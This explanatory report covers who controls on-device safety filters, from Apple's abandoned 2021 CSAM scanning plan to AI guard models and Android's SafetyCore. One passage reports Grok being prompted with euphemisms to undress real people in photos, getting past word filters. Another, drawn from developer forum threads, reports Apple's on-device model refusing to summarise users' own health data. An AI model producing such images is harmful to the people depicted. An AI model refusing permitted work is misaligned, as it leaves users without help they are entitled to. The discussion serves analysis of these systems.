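# Who controls the rules when AI safety filters run on personal devices

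## On-device filters and the 2021 dispute over phone scanning

An on-device filter is software that checks content on a person's own phone, tablet or laptop and then warns about it, blurs it, blocks it or stops it from being produced. The content need not go to a company's server first. Someone has to decide what the filter looks for, how close a match must be and what happens next, and the device's owner usually makes only some of those decisions.

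If a stranger on a train sends a nude photograph over AirDrop, Apple's short-range file sharing, an iPhone with Sensitive Content Warning switched on warns its owner before displaying the picture. The phone does all the analysis itself, and Apple does not receive the picture. Apple described the feature in an August 2023 letter, which Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* reprinted in full on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Apple decides what counts as a sensitive picture, although the owner chooses whether to run the filter. Google ships a comparable component for Android, called SafetyCore.

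Engineers, officials and campaigners have argued about this division of control since August 2021, when Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and report people who had a collection of it. Apple never launched the system, but the arguments are relevant to newer proposals such as Britain's planned block on nude images.

### The parts of a filter

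The first of a filter's six parts is the content it can reach, such as the messages in one app or everything on the screen. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the best-known critique of Apple's plan, pointed out that people can escape a scanner inside one messaging app by moving to another app, but that a scanner inside the operating system could monitor every app and control the device itself.

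The detector works from either a list of known items or a trained model called a classifier. List-based detectors use hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from files. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, the smallest change to a file produces a quite different fingerprint. A perceptual hash stays the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes or recompresses an image, which makes it useful for recognising copies. A classifier learns from examples to score how likely content is to belong to some category, so it can flag a picture that nobody has catalogued.

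The third part is the set of hazard categories, the named classes of content the filter is meant to catch, such as nudity or weapons. The threshold is the score, or the number of matches, above which the filter acts. The action may be a warning, a blur, a block or a refusal. The last parts are the channels that connect the filter to the outside. A reporting channel, if there is one, sends results to someone other than the user, and an update channel brings new rules or a new model to phones already in use.

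Different parties can control different parts of a filter, as in Apple's 2021 plan for a nudity warning in its Messages app. Apple trained the classifier and fixed the category, sexually explicit images. Parents decided whether the filter ran on a child's account. The child decided at each warning whether to go ahead, and the parents of a child under 13 could ask to be notified if the child did. New versions of the classifier would arrive only with Apple's ordinary system updates. A year before Apple's announcement, Paul Rosenzweig's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning*, published in Lawfare, had listed most of these choices as open policy questions, including who compiles the list of prohibited content, who defines the terms for adding to it, and whether a user can switch the check off.

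On-device filters have quite different uses. Some, such as Sensitive Content Warning, protect the owner from what others send. Others restrain an AI model that runs on the device, for instance through a guard model, a classifier that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. A third use, called client-side scanning, is to search the owner's pictures and messages for illegal material on behalf of someone else, who is usually told about a match. Owners have little reason to defeat a filter that protects them, but the people targeted by client-side scanning have strong reason to defeat it.

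### Apple's plan of August 2021

Interest in client-side scanning grew out of encryption. Many companies that store or carry pictures use their own servers to compare them with hashes of known abuse images. American companies must report what they find to a clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) defines a service as end-to-end encrypted if only the sender and the authorised recipients know the keys that encrypt and decrypt the data. The company carrying the message cannot read it, and so cannot compare its pictures with the hashes. Client-side scanning avoids this problem by checking pictures on the phone, before encryption or after decryption.

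Levy and Robinson (2022) wrote in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* that NCMEC received 29.4 million reports in 2021. Reports from industry led British police to conduct over 6,500 arrests or voluntary interviews that year, and led the authorities to safeguard or protect over 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson could not link particular reports to particular convictions, and they warned that the 29.4 million figure is a poor measure of the scale of harm because many of the reports involved people sharing viral images in disgust or as a bad joke.

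On 5 August 2021, Apple announced three changes on one web page: the warning in Messages, new guidance in Siri and search, and a check on pictures to be uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo store. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) criticized Apple for presenting them together. Fortune (2021) reported that the iCloud check was the most controversial.

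Apple relied on outside organisations for its list of hashes. It could not fingerprint abuse images itself, because NCMEC is the only non-governmental body in the United States that may legally hold them. In its published threat model, Apple (2021) assumed that error or coercion might put hashes of other pictures on the list it received. To guard against this, Apple would keep only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two separate sovereign jurisdictions. It would then encrypt ("blind") the list so that nobody could read the hashes off a phone, and ship it to users everywhere inside the same signed operating system.

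Before uploading a picture to iCloud Photos, the phone computed the picture's NeuralHash, Apple's own perceptual hash, which stayed the same if the picture was slightly cropped, resized or turned black and white. The phone compared this hash with the blinded list using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that kept the phone from learning the result. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), the phone then packed the encrypted result, the hash and a reduced version of the picture into a "safety voucher" and uploaded it with the picture.

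Apple could not read anything from a single match. The vouchers used threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into many shares so that nobody can rebuild it without a set number of them. In Apple's example, a secret is split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten, so any ten shares rebuild it and nine reveal nothing. Apple expected to set the threshold at 30 matching pictures for the launch. Phones would also add some synthetic vouchers containing only noise, to keep Apple from counting the matches on accounts below the threshold.

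Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers could open the vouchers for only the matching pictures. A second, independent perceptual hash would test the reduced pictures again to exclude images that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash. An Apple reviewer would then look at the remaining pictures. If they were CSAM, Apple would disable the account and send a report to NCMEC, which works with the police. The account holder could appeal.

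Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches among 100 million photographs that were not CSAM, and none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures. To be cautious, Apple assumed an error rate of one in a million, roughly thirty times the rate it had measured. If false matches occur independently, a person with a million photographs should expect one, and the chance of reaching the 30-match threshold is around one in 10^33. A library would need almost six million pictures before that chance reached one in a trillion. This calculation is too optimistic for a library full of near-identical shots, where one false match brings others with it, and it does not account for false matches made on purpose.

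Apple wrote of the list in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) that "we will not accede to any government's request to expand it". It said it would also refuse to have its reviewers report anything except CSAM. For each version of the operating system, Apple would publish a root hash, a single value that stands for the whole encrypted list, so that users could check that their phone carried the official one. Auditors could confirm that the list contained only hashes common to the participating organisations. Users could turn off the scanning by turning off iCloud Photos.

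Some of these protections were mathematical, so Apple's servers could not open a voucher below the threshold even if Apple's managers wanted them to. The threshold value of 30, the two-jurisdiction rule, the restriction to iCloud uploads and the reviewers' instructions were company policy, which Apple could revise in a later release.

### The critics and a defence from GCHQ

In October 2021, Abelson and colleagues, a group of fourteen computer scientists and cryptographers that included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, praised Apple for publishing its design before launch. But they concluded that no form of client-side scanning could give the police substantial help without undue risk to law-abiding people. In July 2022, Levy and Robinson addressed many of the same points and argued that client-side scanning could be safe "in many of the situations one will encounter". Levy was technical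 director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, but they stressed that their paper was not government policy.

Most of the disagreement is about the list. The critics observed that possessing the source images is a crime in many countries, so the public cannot inspect them and has no good way to tell whether anything else has been added. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule would hold only while Apple was able and willing to enforce it. Governments friendly with each other could also submit matching lists, and the critics asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus did so. They noted that Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data into centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed a voting app associated with the opposition politician Alexei Navalny from its Russian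 store.

Levy and Robinson accepted that nobody could yet prove which images a scanner was looking for, but they thought the fix was fairly simple. The world's child-protection charities would agree on one list and publish a root hash computed from it, which would change if any entry changed. Every query would fail unless the list matched the published root. Independent auditors would check that the images behind the list were abuse images. In 2022 there was no common list and there were legal obstacles to the audits, but Levy and Robinson expected both problems to be resolved.

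Their scheme would probably expose a secret addition to the list. It would offer much less protection against a legislature that openly adds a category, because the audit would only confirm the new list. Abelson and colleagues also described a trick that could get past an auditor. An attacker alters a genuine abuse image until its hash matches that of another picture, such as a photograph of the Tiananmen protests. Anyone who inspects the list sees only abuse images, but phones now flag the protest photograph too. In Apple's design, a human reviewer would have had a good chance of catching this because the flagged pictures would plainly not be CSAM, but a filter that blocks without reporting has no reviewer.

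The dispute then turned to false matches. A version of NeuralHash was already present in iOS 14, and outsiders reverse-engineered it in about two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had made harmless-looking pictures with the same hash as a chosen target, and someone released a toolkit for making more. Such pictures could overwhelm the reviewers or cast suspicion on whoever received them. Levy and Robinson answered that a company moderator reviews each machine match first, followed by NCMEC and then the national agency, so no match goes straight to the police. They knew of no real-world attack on perceptual hashing in over a decade of widespread use, although that record comes from servers, where attackers cannot take the software apart.

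The layers of review seem to protect well against attempts to frame someone with fake matches, and Apple's second hash strengthens that protection. But they would not stop someone from sending real abuse images to an enemy and then alerting the authorities, which already happens to journalists. Review also takes a lot of work at scale. The critics calculated that if a scanner erred on one message in a thousand, companies would have to assess millions of the billions of messages people send each day.

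Offenders can evade scanning by altering images. Abelson and colleagues cited an experiment in which researchers could alter 99.9 per cent of the images they tried, almost imperceptibly, so that a perceptual hash no longer matched. Offenders can also modify the app or avoid phones that scan. Levy and Robinson conceded this for offenders who trade pictures with one another, but argued that it hardly matters when an adult is grooming a child, because the child will not be running a modified app. For that case they proposed, among other things, a language model that runs entirely on the phone, looks for signs of grooming, warns the potential victim and suggests reporting the conversation. This is much closer to Sensitive Content Warning than to Apple's photo matching, and many of the critics' objections are weaker against it because the person it protects decides whether to report.

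The two papers also disagree about whether client-side scanning works against the user. Abelson and colleagues wrote that antivirus software and ad blockers protect the user, whereas client-side scanning acts against the user, on everybody's device, without a warrant or individual suspicion. They wanted surveillance limited to particular suspects and purposes. Levy and Robinson replied that antivirus and fraud-detection tools sometimes incriminate the user too. They added that everyone benefits from not receiving abuse images, and that victims benefit when their pictures stop circulating. The comparison with antivirus is weak on the most important point, the user's choice. People install antivirus software for their own benefit and can remove it, but a scanner that its targets could remove would catch few of them.

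### Apple drops the plan

Apple postponed the launch in early September 2021, about a month after announcing it. Fortune reported that Apple's offer of an outside auditor had not satisfied the privacy groups. In December 2022, Apple told *Wired* that it had abandoned the iCloud tool. Apple said companies could protect children without "combing through personal data", in a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, noted that Apple announced fully encrypted iCloud backups around the same time.

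Apple explained its decision more fully in August 2023, after a new child-safety group, the Heat Initiative, wrote to complain. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) noted that Apple had given no reason when it made the decision the previous December. In the company's reply, Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that Apple had considered scanning "from virtually every angle" and found it impossible to implement in practice without endangering users' security and privacy. He argued that scanning everyone's stored pictures would give data thieves new openings. Searching for one kind of content could also create a desire to search for others, in other formats and on other encrypted services, and a system built for one government might have to be used for another. He added that innocent people on other platforms had already come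 under suspicion over ordinary pictures of their babies.

Neuenschwander also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured a tool for one type of surveillance to look for political activity or religious persecution. In 2021 Apple had offered the root hashes, the overlapping lists, the auditors and its own refusal as an answer to that question. Neuenschwander did not explain in the letter what had gone wrong with any of them. Parts of the letter concern scanning in the cloud, which the 2021 design had set out to avoid. The letter is therefore better evidence of how Apple had come to judge the pressures on such a system than of a flaw in the cryptography. In *Bugs in our pockets*, the peer-reviewed version of their critique, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024) noted the apparent withdrawal and repeated their conclusion.

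Apple continued to classify pictures on phones. In the same letter, Neuenschwander described an expansion of Communication Safety, the nudity filter for children's accounts that had developed from the Messages warning.

### Known images or a classifier, reporting or blocking

The nudity filters that survived use a different kind of detector from the abandoned design, which checked pictures against a hash list. A hash list finds only copies of pictures already catalogued. Apple assured its customers in 2021 that a parent's photograph of a child in the bath would not match, because it was not on the list. But a hash list also misses abuse images that are new. Kamara and colleagues cited a study in which 84 per cent of reported abuse images had appeared in only one report, so a list of known images would have missed most of them.

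A classifier closes some of that gap and is usually the better tool for video and text, but it is harder to audit. What it flags as nudity depends on its training pictures and the labels people gave them, and it has no list of entries for an auditor to check. Apple's method of keeping only the overlap between two organisations' lists has no obvious equivalent for a trained model. A published root hash could show that every phone carries the same model, but not what the model flags. Any detector also produces more borderline cases when it searches for a topic instead of a known file. Europol, the EU's police agency, was using some 5,000 keywords to search for talk of drugs and guns, and Abelson and colleagues expected that the same list on everyone's phone would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists.

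Whether a filter reports its results affects both encryption and the harm its mistakes can do. Kamara and colleagues reasoned that the privacy guarantee of end-to-end encryption may survive if only the user sees the result of a check, but not if the result goes to a server. They still had reservations about hash lists on phones, which bad actors might manipulate even if the filter sends no report. Mistakes do less harm when nothing leaves the device. Apple pointed out that a teenager who taps past a mistaken warning in Messages sees a harmless picture, and nobody else is told. In the iCloud design, 30 mistakes on one account would have exposed private photographs to Apple's servers and perhaps to a reviewer.

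Abelson and colleagues held that their analysis applied regardless of who was notified, even to scanners that only block the user or ask them to reconsider. This seems right about control of the list, since a hidden entry can be used to block a protest photograph as easily as to report it. Extra code on the phone may also contain exploitable bugs whether or not it reports to anyone. The claim is much weaker for framing a user and for bulk police searches, because both require a way to send data off the device. However, an ordinary software update can add this ability to a filter that ships without it.

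## How hazard categories are written into a filter and who can change them

A filter may keep its rules in a list of forbidden items, in the weights (the learned numbers) of a trained classifier, or in a written policy that a language model receives together with the content it is checking. How much an update must contain to make the filter catch something new depends on which of these it uses. Adding one item is easiest with a list and hardest with a classifier. A written policy is nearly as easy to extend as a list, and one new sentence can cover a whole class of content.

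### Lists of hashes, words and patterns

For pictures, the entries on a list are usually perceptual hashes, as in Apple's 2021 plan. For text, they are words, phrases or patterns, such as sixteen digits in a row for a card number. The software company Cloudera sells text filters of this kind for AI systems. Its *Content filters in Guardrails* describes them as fast and deterministic, so the same text always gives the same result, and they work without a language model. Chinese regulators also use keyword lists and banks of test questions to control what AI models may say.

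Lists are small enough for any phone. A million 16-byte hashes take up 16 megabytes. Anyone who can open a word list can see the rule, although a list of hashes reveals very little.

A word list misses anything phrased in words it doesn't contain, much as a hash list misses new pictures. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, January 2026) describes how users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, asked it to undress real people in photographs. Some typed "strip" or "nude", which a word list would catch. Others asked it to "show their natural state", and a list that blocked those words would also block a lot of harmless writing about landscapes.

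### Classifiers trained on fixed categories

A classifier gives an item x a score s(x), usually between 0 and 1, and the filter acts when s(x) reaches the threshold t. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes a version for text that splits a passage into sentences and scores each one for how likely it is to be harmful, based on the words, their relationships and the context.

People write a policy, label thousands of examples according to it, and train the model until its scores agree with the labels. The model contains no written copy of the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier built this way is never given the policy and can only infer it from what the labelled examples have in common. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier.

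Developers therefore have to choose the categories before training. One widely used list comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds AI benchmarks. The list has thirteen hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. Meta trained its Llama Guard 3 models to sort prompts and responses into these categories, and added a fourteenth, abuse of code interpreters, to the larger model.

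Other developers use different lists. According to *Nemotron Content Safety*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, the chipmaker NVIDIA uses 22 categories, the last of which is "Immoral/Unethical". *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, has eight broad groups, including one for politically sensitive content. A phone maker that adopts someone else's guard model also adopts its categories unless it retrains the model.

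Guard models of this type vary a lot in size. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI reasoning models, lists versions of Llama Guard with 1 billion, 8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the smallest takes up about half a gigabyte of memory and the largest about six. The smallest would fit on a recent phone, but the largest would fill most of the memory on many of them. An image classifier for a single category such as nudity can be far smaller, and phones have run such classifiers for years.

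A classifier is reliable only on content that resembles its training examples. It generally misses hazards outside its categories, and it cannot easily account for who is asking. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of content that is appropriate in a tool for cybersecurity researchers but could do serious harm on a mental-health platform. Most existing guard models would label it the same way in both places.

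### Policies that a model reads at the moment of use

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model takes a policy and the content to check, and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI suggested that a video-game forum could use it to find posts about cheating, a category that no general safety list would contain. The forum's operators would only have to describe what they meant by cheating.

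Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, is smaller and answers one yes/no question at a time. Its input has three fields: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the text or image to check. The model computes two numbers, z_yes and z_no, which measure how strongly it favours each answer. The score is

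s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

and the content counts as a violation if s is above 0.5.

To train the model to follow the question rather than just detect unpleasant content, Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it violated one category but not a closely related one. For example, the correct label for a passage about setting fire to a house with people asleep inside would be "yes" if the question is about physical violence and "no" if it is about the related category. They generated about 4.4 million samples this way.

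They then tested Shieldstral on 52 narrow categories drawn up separately from the training categories, and it reached an F1 score of 91.3 per cent. F1 combines the share of violations that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1 per cent, but it writes out a long chain of reasoning before each answer, whereas Shieldstral produces a single word. Both scores are impressive for rules the models were not trained on, but language models wrote the test passages, and real messages are probably messier.

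Other tests have given weaker results. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies at once, in which an answer counted as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. The larger model did so 46.3 per cent of the time and the smaller one 43.6 per cent. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model working from the policy alone. When the SingGuard team changed the rules at the moment of use, their model followed the new rules with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for a general-purpose model.

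A model may make these errors partly because it keeps applying what it learned in training. Willner, who co-founded a company that sells a policy-reading classifier, wrote that even the most advanced models tend to label content according to their own safety training. OpenAI warned that a model's written reasoning can also include invented material that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

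Shieldstral is more likely than gpt-oss-safeguard to run on a phone. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) gives the model's full size as 3.8 billion parameters, which would take about two gigabytes at four bits each. The hosting company FriendliAI recommends Shieldstral for "edge or low-resource devices" in its copy of the model card, but warns that disguised text, very long documents and some languages make it less reliable. TechInformed reported that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model needs a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. That model also cannot check pictures.

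The distinction between trained categories and written policies is not sharp. *TRACE* lists ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, as unable to accept user-defined categories, but Calvi and colleagues list it as adaptable. Many guard models accept some changes to their instructions but follow unfamiliar instructions badly.

### The layers around Apple's on-device model

Apple has combined these methods. In August 2024, a Reddit user found what looked like Apple's prompts in a system folder of a test version of macOS 15.1. *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (Willison, 2024) reports that one prompt, for an image generator's safety filter, instructed a language model to label each request safe or unsafe and to name any of twelve categories it violated. The categories were CSEAI (child sexual exploitation and abuse imagery), drugs, gore, harassment, hate, nudity or sexual content, offensive words, self-harm, terrorism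 or extremism, toxic content, violence, and weapons.

Apple wrote the list of categories into the prompt as ordinary text and could add one by typing another word. But the prompt did not define the categories, so what counted as "toxic" depended on what the model had learned in training. Willison thought users would find the filter easy to trick. The prompt is from a 2024 test version and may not resemble what Apple uses now, although outsiders have since decrypted some of the safety files Apple ships.

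In 2025, Apple let other companies' apps use the language model built into its devices, with protections it described as four layers. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because a harmful result gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

1. Apple's own guardrails check everything that goes into the model and everything that comes out. Apple trained them, and they block content that it considers harmful.
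2. The app developer writes safety instructions, which the model is trained to follow in preference to whatever the user types. Apple cautioned that this is "not bulletproof".
3. The developer controls how the user's words reach the model. An app can pass them on unchanged, wrap them in a prompt of its own, or offer only a menu of ready-made prompts.
4. The developer adds protections for the particular app. Apple suggested a list of forbidden keywords for a trivia game, or a trained classifier for developers with the expertise to build one.

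Apple writes the rules in the first layer and the developer writes the rest. Apple (2025) described its layer as enforcing a base level of safety on every app.

Apple replaced the models in 2026 with a third generation that includes a 3-billion-parameter model for ordinary devices and a 20-billion-parameter one for its most capable hardware. The larger model stays in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, so a phone can now hold a model that would once have needed a server. Apple wrote that a safety taxonomy helps it identify sensitive content, and that it uses separate guardrail models for particular languages. The announcement did not list the taxonomy's categories.

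The main language model can also refuse a request that the guardrails have let through. Apple engineers explained the difference in a question session at the company's annual conference, according to a developer's notes (Gubarenko, 2026, *WWDC26*). A guardrail error comes from a moderation model that checks the input or output, while a refusal comes from the language model itself. The rule behind a refusal is therefore stored in the main model's weights, where it is even harder to find than a rule in a classifier.

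An update can change such a rule without any announcement. In *Model-level refusal regression on iOS 27 beta for health app prompts*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a health app reported that prompts summarising a user's own glucose and menstrual-cycle data had worked on iOS 26. On a test version of iOS 27, the model refused all of them, even though they passed the guardrails. The only explanation was an error message that they might contain sensitive content. A second developer reported the same problem with a journaling app. Neither developer had changed anything, and they could not look up which rule had changed. Apple had not confirmed the cause, and test versions often have faults that a company fixes before release.

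### One banned flag in three kinds of filter

Suppose a government bans a separatist movement's flag and asks a phone maker to block pictures of it. The phone maker already has a filter for other content.

If the filter uses a hash list, an engineer collects known pictures of the flag, computes their hashes and adds them to the list, without retraining anything. A thousand new entries of 16 bytes each come to 16 kilobytes, which the phone maker could send out overnight. The filter would then block a poster that thousands of people had shared, but would miss a photograph taken at a march that morning. This is a serious weakness, because the government wants to ban a symbol and the list covers only particular pictures of it.

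Outsiders could see that the list had grown and that any published root hash had changed, but they couldn't learn from either what the new entries depicted. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule of 2021 would have made the request harder to carry out.

A trained classifier takes much more work to change. The phone maker needs a large set of flag pictures, including ones in which the flag is folded, far away, badly lit or printed on a shirt, as well as pictures that should not count, such as similar flags and football scarves in the same colours. Someone has to decide whether a museum exhibit or a newspaper photograph is a violation, and annotators have to label the pictures accordingly. Engineers then retrain the classifier, check that it still works on the old categories, and ship new weights. Willner wrote that relabelling alone has historically taken weeks or months. A phone maker could shorten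 the process by training a small add-on to an image model already on the phone, but it would still need the labelled pictures.

The finished classifier could block the photograph from the march. Outsiders would see that the weights had changed, as they do in any update, but would learn about the flag only by testing the phone with pictures of it. The phone maker would not need to announce a new category, because it could label the flag as extremism, a category that already appeared in Apple's 2024 prompt.

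If a policy-reading model accepts images, an engineer can add one question: "Does this picture show the flag of the movement?" A careful engineer would test the question on a few hundred pictures but would not have to retrain the model, and the update would be smaller than a text message. If the model does not know the flag, the engineer can describe its colours and emblem, and can add another clause to make an exception for museums.

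How well this would work is uncertain. Calvi and colleagues used text to test how well Shieldstral applies new categories. For training on images, they generated questions from a fixed set of 14 subcategories covering sexual content, violence, hate and illegal content. SingGuard accepts images together with new rules, but at 74 per cent accuracy it would make many mistakes on a phone with thousands of photographs. A well-known flag is easier to detect than the content most new rules would cover, however, because its design is fixed and it probably appears many times in the training data of general image models.

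The new question could be the most visible of these changes or one of the least, depending on how the phone maker stores and distributes the policy file. If the file were readable, anyone who opened it would find the flag mentioned by name, just as the Reddit user found Apple's twelve categories. If the phone maker encrypted the file, or sent the new question only to phones in one country, people would again have to discover the rule by testing the filter.

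Adding a category to a policy-reading model therefore takes about as much work as writing a new sentence. Willner produced a working filter for requests to undress people in about an hour, spending half the time on a first draft and half on difficult cases. He had not tested it on a second set of examples and expected it to do somewhat worse there. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) likewise advertises that customers can change the policy without retraining the model. However, FriendliAI's copy of the model card advises asking about one policy at a time, so a filter with fifty separate rules would have to run the model fifty times on each picture. An operator can instead list several categories in the instruction and ask one broad question, but the answer will not show which category the picture violated.

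Making categories easier to change weakens an unintended protection against government demands. If a filter uses a trained classifier, the company can truthfully tell a government that adding a category would take months and might not work. A company whose model reads a written policy can still refuse, but it can no longer say the change is impractical. The flexibility also lets the company correct a bad rule in minutes, and could let parents or owners write their own rules.

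Much of the necessary technology is already on phones. Apple announced in *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) that its on-device model can answer questions about pictures as well as text. An app developer could ask the model whether a photograph shows a particular flag and hide it if the answer is yes. Apple presented the feature as a way to build helpful apps, and applying such a question to every picture on the phone would require a separate decision.

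### Changing a rule by moving the threshold

A filter can also become stricter while its categories stay the same. If a phone maker lowers a nudity filter's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, the filter also flags pictures that score between those values. Some will be nudes that it used to miss, and others will be beach photographs or paintings. If the change raises the share of innocent pictures flagged from 0.1 to 1 per cent, someone with 10,000 innocent photographs will get about 100 false warnings instead of about 10.

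For Shieldstral, the effect of the threshold follows directly from the formula for the score. The score is above t if

z_yes − z_no > ln(t / (1 − t)).

At the standard threshold of 0.5, the right-hand side is zero, so the model's score for "yes" only has to be slightly higher than its score for "no". At 0.9 it has to be about 2.2 higher, and at 0.1 the filter acts even if the score for "yes" is nearly 2.2 lower. In the sample code that FriendliAI reproduces, the threshold is a single number that anyone running the model can edit. A user can also make a policy-reading model stricter through written instructions, such as telling it to apply a low tolerance.

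Training can shift the balance in the same way. Calvi and colleagues compared two versions of their model on the same categories. The version trained only on public data caught 46 per cent of violations, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. After further training on the generated examples, the model caught 95 per cent, but only 76 per cent of its flags were correct. A list of categories would look the same for both versions, although the second would interrupt people far more often.

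Companies that sell AI tools to businesses often let the customer choose this balance. IBM's *Removing harmful language from model input and output* describes sliders that adjust a guard model's sensitivity, and Google Cloud offers relaxed, balanced and strict settings. Apple makes the choice itself for the guardrails on its devices. It said it had adjusted them in iOS 26.4 to reduce false positives and was improving them further in iOS 27. It did not say whether it had moved a threshold or retrained a model, and users would find it hard to tell.

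App developers have some influence over these adjustments. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, another thread on Apple's forum, an Apple engineer asked developers to send in prompts that the guardrails had wrongly blocked. One developer complained in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that iOS 27 had blocked a harmless sporting name. Such reports may lead Apple to relax a rule, but Apple decides whether to act on them.

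### Who can change each part

The company that makes the operating system has the most control, partly because many app developers use the model that comes with the phone, including its guardrails. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* observed that phones have limited memory and good models are large, so many developers cannot practically include their own.

Governments usually get the company to change a filter by passing laws, attaching conditions to sales or making requests, and rarely edit it directly. Apple (2025) wrote that it follows local laws and regulations as it extends its AI features to new languages and regions.

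Owners have more control over a model they install themselves than over a built-in filter. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that Mistral does not run Shieldstral as an online service, so users have to host it themselves. Someone who runs it on a laptop can write the policy, choose the threshold and delete the model.

The table shows what each party can usually do with filters built into a phone or tablet. The details vary between products and countries.

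| Part of the filter | Vendor | App developer | State | Parent | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of hashes or words | Writes and ships it | Can add a separate list inside the app | Can require new entries by law | Cannot edit it | Cannot edit it |
| Trained classifier | Trains and replaces it | Can add another one inside the app | Can require a new category | Cannot edit it | Cannot edit it |
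| Written policy | Writes the built-in policy | Writes the app's instructions | Can require particular rules | Only if the vendor provides a setting | Only if the vendor provides a setting |
| Threshold | Sets it | Sets it for the app's own classifier; can relax some of Apple's guardrails | Can require stricter filtering | Usually cannot change it | Usually cannot change it |
| Action after a match | Chooses between a warning, a blur and a block | Chooses what the app shows after a block | Can require a block | Can sometimes ask for a notification | Can dismiss a warning, but not a block |
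| On/off switch | Decides whether there is one and sets the default | Controls the app's own filters | Can require the filter to stay on | Often controls it on a child's account | Controls it for optional filters such as Sensitive Content Warning |
| Updates | Signs and sends them | Updates the app only | Can make them a condition of sale | Can delay them on a child's device | Can usually delay them |

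## Privacy when the filter reports to nobody

SafetyCore, Google's filter component for Android, can check a picture for nudity without sending Google the picture or the result. People who accept that description still disagree about whether the check invades the device owner's privacy. Some care about who learns what is in the picture, while others object to any inspection they did not ask for.

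### SafetyCore's arrival on Android phones

In October 2024, Google (2024) announced an optional nudity filter for Google Messages, its texting app. The filter blurs pictures that may contain nudity and interrupts anyone about to send or forward one. It would be off by default for adults and on for users under 18. Google wrote that it would not have access to the pictures or know that the filter had detected anything. It did not mention that separate software would do the detecting.

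That software began to appear on phones in November. The app store described it only as a "system service that provides safety features for Android devices", according to Android Authority's *Google's new app will help warn you about nude images in Messages* (2024). Phones installed it without asking their owners, and it had no screen or settings of its own. Complaints multiplied in February 2025. *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes*, by the security company Kaspersky, reported more than a billion installations and an average rating of 2.4 stars. Kaspersky found no privacy fault in the software and concluded that people mainly objected to the lack of any warning, explanation or choice, and some thought the app was a virus.

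SafetyCore checks a picture only when an app gives it that particular picture and asks for a classification. It runs its model on the phone and returns the result to the app, which decides what to do. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* states that the component sends no "identifiable data", classified content or results to Google's servers. According to Google's instructions for the feature in Google Messages, the check runs only when the warnings are on. Someone who taps a blurred picture can read advice, block the sender's number or view the picture anyway.

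### GrapheneOS and the critics

In February 2025, the GrapheneOS project, which develops a version of Android built for privacy and security, disputed many users' assumption that SafetyCore was a new form of client-side scanning. It wrote that SafetyCore lets apps label content locally and warn their users, and that this differs from looking for illegal content and reporting it to a service. Such reporting, it said, would greatly violate people's privacy and produce false positives.

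The developers gave more technical detail in a forum thread, *Response to dishonest attacks on the GrapheneOS project by Robert Braxman*. Android's permissions do not give SafetyCore access to the user's data, so it can process only what apps send it. It has no means of reporting to a service and cannot detect CSAM. Any app could do the same by including its own model. Google also told the security news site The Hacker News that SafetyCore does not do client-side scanning and that users "are in control".

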